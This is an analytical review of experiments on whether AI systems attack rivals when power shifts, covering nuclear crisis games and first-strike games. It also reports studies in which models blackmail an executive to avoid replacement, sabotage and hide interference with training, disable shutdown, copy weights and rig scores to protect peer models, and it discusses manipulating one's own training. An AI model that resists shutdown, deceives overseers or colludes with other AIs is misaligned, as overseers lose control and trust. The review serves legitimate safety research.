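States seldom face complete elimination. Germany and Japan suffered total defeat in 1945, yet by the 1980s they were among the richest countries in the world. An AI that its rival might delete has more to lose from a failed attack, but also from living beside a stronger rival. Suppose victory is worth 1, an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success, and peace with a stronger rival is worth 0.7. If defeat is worth 0.3, because a defeated state can expect to recover, attacking is worth 0.72, slightly more than peace. If defeat means deletion, attacking is worth only 0.6 and peace is better. But if there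 is also a 20 per cent chance that the stronger rival would later delete the weaker one, peace is worth 0.56 and attacking is better again. The threat of elimination can therefore make attacking either more or less attractive.

A government in decline can look for allies instead of attacking, as Britain did when Germany was catching up, and many governments have to persuade voters or soldiers that a war is worth fighting. Two AIs might have neither restraint, although a weaker AI could look for allies among people or other AIs. An AI could also prepare an attack much faster than a government can mobilise an army, which would leave less time for talks.

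The laboratory results have different weaknesses. Tingley's students earned about $20 each, and those in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues about $10. A student who lost a fight still played the next round. Attacks became more common when fighting cost little, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to AIs because it follows from the incentives and the effect was large. If AIs could attack each other while losing little, the version with a 71.8 per cent attack rate would be the closest match.

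The students' restraint is less certain to carry over to AI systems. Many of them accepted an equal split when a calculating player would have fought, and some trusted a stranger's word after a short chat. This may reflect a sense of fairness that an AI need not share. Tingley's students also played closer to the model's predictions as they gained experience. A capable AI might start out closer to those predictions, and so attack more consistently when attacking had the higher expected payoff. It would also be less likely to fight when peace had the higher expected payoff, whereas the students fought in 41 per cent of the rounds in which an adequate offer was possible.

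## Experiments with language models

Researchers can also use language models instead of students. Language models are the existing systems most like the AIs in titotal's post, they can play hundreds of games at little expense, and they write out their reasons before they act. In some experiments, two or three models play rivals that can attack each other. In others, a single model works as an office assistant or research agent and learns that its employer is about to replace it, or to alter or shut down another model. In nearly all of these experiments, a researcher wrote the role that the model plays.

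### Nuclear crises between fictional states

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises, 329 turns in all. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Whichever state acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game.

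Two of the seven scenarios are about shifting power. A rising challenger faces an established power in decline, and the two states swap roles between the scenarios. In every one of these games, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted, along with arguments that the opportunity might not return.

Bargaining theory predicts the declining side's haste. In one game, Claude led the declining state and wrote that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further". But the rising side hurried just as much, and Claude called one such crisis its "decisive moment", although a state whose power is growing should want to wait. Payne counts the rising side's haste as support for power transition theory, which expects the challenger to attack. Since both sides hurried, however, falling power cannot be the whole reason.

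"Every game" also means six games at most, because Payne used these scenarios only in the nine games without a deadline, and at least three of those were about an alliance. An argument can also appear in a game without affecting how it is played. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its power-transition games and never went beyond limited nuclear use in them.

Much of the reasoning may have come from the prompts. Payne told the rising state that this was "your moment to challenge the established order" and that failure would confirm its subordination. He told the declining state that looking weak would speed up its decline. Claude twice cited the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" as if it were part of the scenario. It does not appear in the prompts Payne printed, so Claude either received a fuller version or treated its own inference as an instruction.

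In a scenario about an expected first strike, Payne's prompt warned that the window for preemptive action was closing rapidly. Gemini borrowed this wording, writing "The window for preemptive action is closing", and launched an all-out nuclear war on turn 4. The prompt did not determine the outcome, since Claude doubted the intelligence reports in the same scenario, opened without escalating and eventually won.

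A more basic problem is that power does not shift in these games. State A starts with 1,944 warheads and the smaller army, and State B with 347 warheads and the larger army, regardless of which one is described as the rising power. Their forces shrink in combat, and Payne describes no rule that lets the rising state grow. The declining state would lose nothing if both sides waited ten turns. The models were therefore reacting to the scenario's description of decline, since the military figures showed none. A few cues were enough to make them argue like a declining state in the theory of preventive war.

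### The effect of a deadline

Payne set a final turn in 12 of the games. If neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. The table gives each model's record against the other two. The last two columns show the average level of the model's actions on Payne's scale, where 80 is a full conventional assault, 175 is moving nuclear weapons forward and 1,000 is strategic nuclear war.

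| | Won, no deadline | Won, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 kept expecting restraint from its opponent in games without a deadline, showed restraint itself and lost ground. When a game had a deadline, it could hold back for most of the game and then attack near the end. In one game, the side that held more territory after turn 15 would get an entire mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

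This is how titotal's desperate AI reasons, since even a dangerous gamble looks better than peace once peace means certain defeat. For a slower-growing system, the equivalent of the final turn is the day its rival becomes too strong to challenge, although that day would be much harder to identify than a turn number in a prompt.

GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against the other models, and all six wins came in games with deadlines. This would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if the wins had fallen at random, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the scenarios also differed. The games without deadlines were about alliances and power transitions, while some of those with deadlines involved an enemy about to launch or a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the story. In earlier rounds where Payne did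 not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even in the first-strike scenario, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered. The finding is limited to GPT-5.2, since the other two models' average actions hardly changed.

GPT-5.2 also never chose the most extreme option, all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more severe one, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 started two all-out wars, both because the simulation had replaced a less severe action it chose. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

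### Concealment and concession in Payne's games

A leader that is growing more slowly than its rivals and plans an attack has reason to hide its preparations, and Claude's announcements would have helped it do so. Its mild actions matched what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but when its actions reached the level of nuclear demonstrations, threats and limited strikes, they went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Its rivals could see this record but failed to adjust.

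GPT-5.2 misled its rivals mainly through its earlier restraint. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. A rival's restraint when it has plenty of time is weak evidence that it will stay restrained when time runs out.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. This seems to be only limited evidence that a weak AI would not submit to a strong one, because Payne's rules gave a state nothing in return for conceding. The weaker side could not accept a smaller share and then keep it safely.

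### Being behind, level or ahead

Payne varied the story and the deadline but not how far behind a state was at the start. Touchent (2026) did vary this in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, where nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest over a resource. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. There were three starting splits of the resource: the state held 10 per cent and its opponent 55, each held 30, or the state held 55 and its opponent 10. Touchent ran each case 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the percentage of English runs that ended in a launch, for the five models least likely to launch.

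| | Behind | Level | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |

The other four, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every position. Claude Opus behaved most like a desperate AI, since it launched only when it was losing. Claude Haiku launched more often when it was level than when it was behind. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when it was winning. Every run was a last round, so these launches are at least consistent with its behaviour under Payne's deadlines.

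Changing the wording or language of the prompt affected launch rates as much as changing whether the model was ahead, level or behind. When Touchent gave the same scenario in Japanese, Claude Opus's launch rate when it was behind fell from 90 to 43 per cent, and Claude Sonnet's rate when it was level fell from 93 to 17 per cent. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt for the state that was ahead, Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. A launch rate from a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how readily a model would attack in general.

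In Touchent's design, the attack also could not fail, whereas Titotal's doomed AI attacks despite slim odds of success. Because the contest was in its last round, neither state could gain or lose power by waiting.

### Attacking or doing nothing

Chupilkin's experiment drops the story about states and lets players only attack, which ends the game, or do nothing. The players rank the outcomes in the same order as titotal's two AIs that are preparing to overthrow humanity, so being attacked while doing nothing is the worst. Chupilkin ran each of four versions of the game 20 times with each of four models, for 320 games in all. In the basic version, two players do not know how many periods the game will last. Each other version changes one feature. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

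| | Basic version | Three players | Known end | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

In the known-end version, Chupilkin told the players that the game would last exactly ten periods. The basic games also stopped after ten, but the players did not know that. Telling them led to an attack in every game, even with Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic version.

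Several models explained their early attacks by reasoning backwards from the tenth and last period. Both players should attack then, because there is no future peace to protect. Restraint in the ninth period is therefore also pointless, and so on back to the first. Three-quarters of these games ended in the first period. GPT-5.2, by contrast, sometimes attacked near the end of Payne's deadline games. A state in Payne's game could still win ground by ordinary means before time ran out, whereas waiting in Chupilkin's game only gives the rival a chance to strike first.

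If rival AIs reasoned this way, peace between them might depend on their not knowing when the rivalry would end. A slower-growing AI that could calculate when its rival would be able to eliminate it would face something like a known end, so a vague forecast might be safer than an exact one.

The prompt ranks the outcomes but does not specify whether players collect a payoff in every period or only when the game ends. A long peace can be worth more than one successful attack if players collect a payoff in every period, but attacking is always better if only the final outcome counts. Claude Sonnet described peace as a continuing series of good results, while GPT-5 argued that attacking at once protected it from the worst outcome. Some of the difference between the models may come from how they understood the rules rather than from how aggressive they are.

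Both players in this game always have equal strength and equal prospects, so the results are evidence about whether models strike first when neither side is gaining on the other. They cannot show which side would attack if one were gaining. Chupilkin lists shifting power among the features that later experiments could add.

### Whether talking helps

When Chupilkin let players send non-binding public messages, the share of games that ended in an attack fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that neither player attack without announcing it one period in advance. A player that broke this rule would have ended the game at once, and its victim could not have punished it, which is the problem Fearon's gunslingers face.

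The timing of the attacks makes it doubtful that the content of the messages made the models less likely to attack. Players sent each message together with an action, and their rivals could read it only in the next period. But 51 of the 52 attacks in the basic version came in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 in the version with messages. The whole reduction, 18 games out of 80, therefore came before anyone had read a message. The models may have attacked less because they expected to be able to communicate, or because the prompt mentioned communication.

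*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) avoided this difficulty by letting players read each other's messages before acting. Four small open-weight models played ten rounds of four games, one of them a prisoner's dilemma. The main measure, how often a player changed its action from one round to the next, fell from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent when players could send messages. A steady player can still be hostile, but the share of rounds in which both players chose the mutually beneficial action also rose, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game.

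This supports Chupilkin's result only loosely, because no player could eliminate another, so a betrayed player could retaliate in the next round. The models also behaved oddly without messages. One of them, Qwen, changed its action after every round in 91.5 per cent of its runs, which looks more like a mechanical habit than a strategy. In a follow-up test, even unrelated text made Qwen steadier, though a real message from its partner had a larger effect. Lorè and colleagues leave open whether larger models would respond the same way.

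In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, two minutes of conversation halved the attack rate among students. This is still the better evidence that talking helps when power is shifting, because the students talked before they chose and the declining player really had worse odds in the second stage.

### Models that learn they will be replaced

A rivalry between an old model and its successor is a more natural scenario for a language model than one between two nuclear-armed states. Titotal used such a rivalry as an example, and researchers can test the old model's side of it by letting a model discover that a better one is about to replace it.

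Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models as email assistants at fictional companies. The assistant could read all of a company's email and send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, its instructions were to serve American interests. It then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace it later that day with a model that shared this outlook. It also read that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair.

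The researchers varied two things separately: whether the company planned a replacement, and whether the company's direction conflicted with the model's goal.

| | No replacement planned | Replacement planned |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict over goals | No harmful behaviour | Harmful behaviour in some models; the successor is better and has the same priorities |
| Conflict over goals | Harmful behaviour in some models | Harmful behaviour in most models; the successor has opposing goals |

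When the models faced both replacement and a goal conflict, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did, though a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 per cent.

In titotal's example, the old version of an AI resists its successor because the successor wants paperclips of a different colour. The most informative case for this example is the one in which the successor had the same priorities as the model it would replace. If conflicting goals were the only reason to resist, every model should have accepted that successor, but some did not. The researchers had given the model no particular goal in this case, so it stood to lose little except its own continued operation.

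This does not establish that the models wanted to survive. The researchers deliberately made blackmail look like the only way to stop the replacement. The emails implied that honest persuasion had already failed, that the chief executive was out of reach and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. Models generally preferred ethical ways to pursue their goals when they had them. The scenario therefore resembles titotal's, in which peace is worth nothing. The blackmail also put pressure on a person without damaging the successor system, so it fell well short of elimination.

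The models might also have recognised the scenario as fiction and played along. In a separate experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more often when it wrote that the situation was real. This makes that explanation less likely, although a model's written judgement may not match what determines its actions.

### How newer models behave

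Developers have since replaced the models in that study. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, write that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. While studying why Claude 4 had blackmailed people, Anthropic experimented with training on fictional stories and on documents about who Claude is. A model may do well on a famous test and still fail in situations its training did not cover, so Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in models from six companies.

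One scenario takes place in a fictional AI laboratory. A team is about to train a model in a way that removes internal features linked to introspection, and the research agent running the job has already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed but removed nothing. It admitted this only after the project leader asked direct questions. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, and it did so once. Many of them interfered openly, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in as many as 13 of 20 runs.

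In this scenario, Gemini was protecting the model that the team was about to alter, and it faced no stronger rival. The scenario also supplied the motive, because its fictional chat history showed Gemini already raising the same objection. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Lynch and colleagues also say that they adjusted the scenario to elicit failures from particular models, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models.

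### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found similar protectiveness in a wider range of models. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, sometimes acted to protect another model as well as themselves. They introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown procedures, pretended to follow instructions and copied a model's weights elsewhere.

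Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes one setup in which a model graded other models. Some graders behaved properly when they thought people were watching, but altered the scores or secretly saved the other model's weights when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told the magazine that the prompt did not mention protecting the other model. A second Fortune article (2026) quotes the researchers' possible explanations, including "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" and something like solidarity among AIs.

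If such an aversion to eliminating other AIs carried over to real rivalries, it would make attacks between AIs less likely. Suppose an AI is ahead of its rival but growing more slowly, and has a 67 per cent chance of winning if it attacks today. If victory is worth 1 to it, defeat 0 and peace 0.6, attacking is worth 0.67 and it should attack. If its dislike of eliminating another AI reduced the value of victory to 0.85, attacking would be worth only 0.57 and it should keep the peace.

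In these tests, however, people were about to shut the other model down, and the model protecting it was not competing with it and lost nothing by saving it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash appear both in this study and in Payne's tournament, where they used nuclear weapons against each other. Payne's prompts presented the opponent as a foreign leader, so the tournament does not show how the models would treat a rival they knew to be an AI. Protectiveness among AIs may also pose a risk to people, because AIs that will not attack one another may find it easier to act together against their overseers.

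### Successors as later versions of the same model

An old model might also regard its successor as a continuation of itself. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes evidence that models sometimes take into account how their behaviour will affect future checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. In some cases they describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

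A model that identifies with its successor loses nothing by being overtaken, as long as its goals carry over. If it expects training to change those goals, it has a reason to influence the training, which is probably easier than sabotaging a finished successor. It would still have to act early, before the successor is complete. The time pressure that titotal described could therefore lead to quiet manipulation instead of an attack.

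### What a direct test would require

A model that plays the leader of State A loses nothing if State A falls. Payne argues that the Cold War flavour of the prompts did not determine the results, since three models behaved very differently with the same instructions. This shows that models play the same role in different ways, but not that any of them had a stake in the outcome. An AI that disabled a rival's servers because it was playing a ruthless commander would do as much damage as one that did so to survive. The difference in motive matters more for predicting behaviour, because a motive that comes from a role ends with the role, whereas an AI's own interest in surviving would persist across tasks.

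Models' written reasoning is also weaker evidence of how they will act than it seems. The LessWrong post distinguishes between whether a model can explain the consequences of an action and how much that knowledge influences what it does. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described accurately how it was losing ground through restraint, but continued to hold back. Counting how often models mention a closing window of opportunity therefore cannot replace measuring how often they attack because of one.

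None of these experiments varies growth rates alone. The basic game that Abbink and colleagues gave to students could be adapted to do this. With 10 tokens to divide in each of the two stages and a fight costing each player 5, a player with an 80 per cent chance of winning can expect 11 tokens from fighting at once. If it will still have an 80 per cent chance in the second stage, its rival can credibly offer it 10 tokens now and 3 later, so it should accept peace. If its chance will fall below 60 per cent, its rival cannot credibly offer it as many as 11 tokens in total, so it should fight.

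An experimenter could vary only that later chance and see whether attacks became more common as it dropped. The prompt would have to avoid words such as "declining" and "last opportunity". The experimenter should also repeat the test in several wordings and languages, because both mattered a lot in Touchent's results.

Testing Titotal's desperate AI would require a second version of this game, because a weak player in the first is easy to satisfy. With a 35 per cent chance of winning now and 10 per cent later, it can expect only 2 tokens from fighting, and its rival can offer it 3. In the second version, the rules would allow no offers and give the weaker player nothing in peace, so it should fight at once for the same 2 tokens. A model that fought in both versions would be treating decline itself as a reason to attack, while one that fought only in the second would be responding to the lack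 of any acceptable peace.
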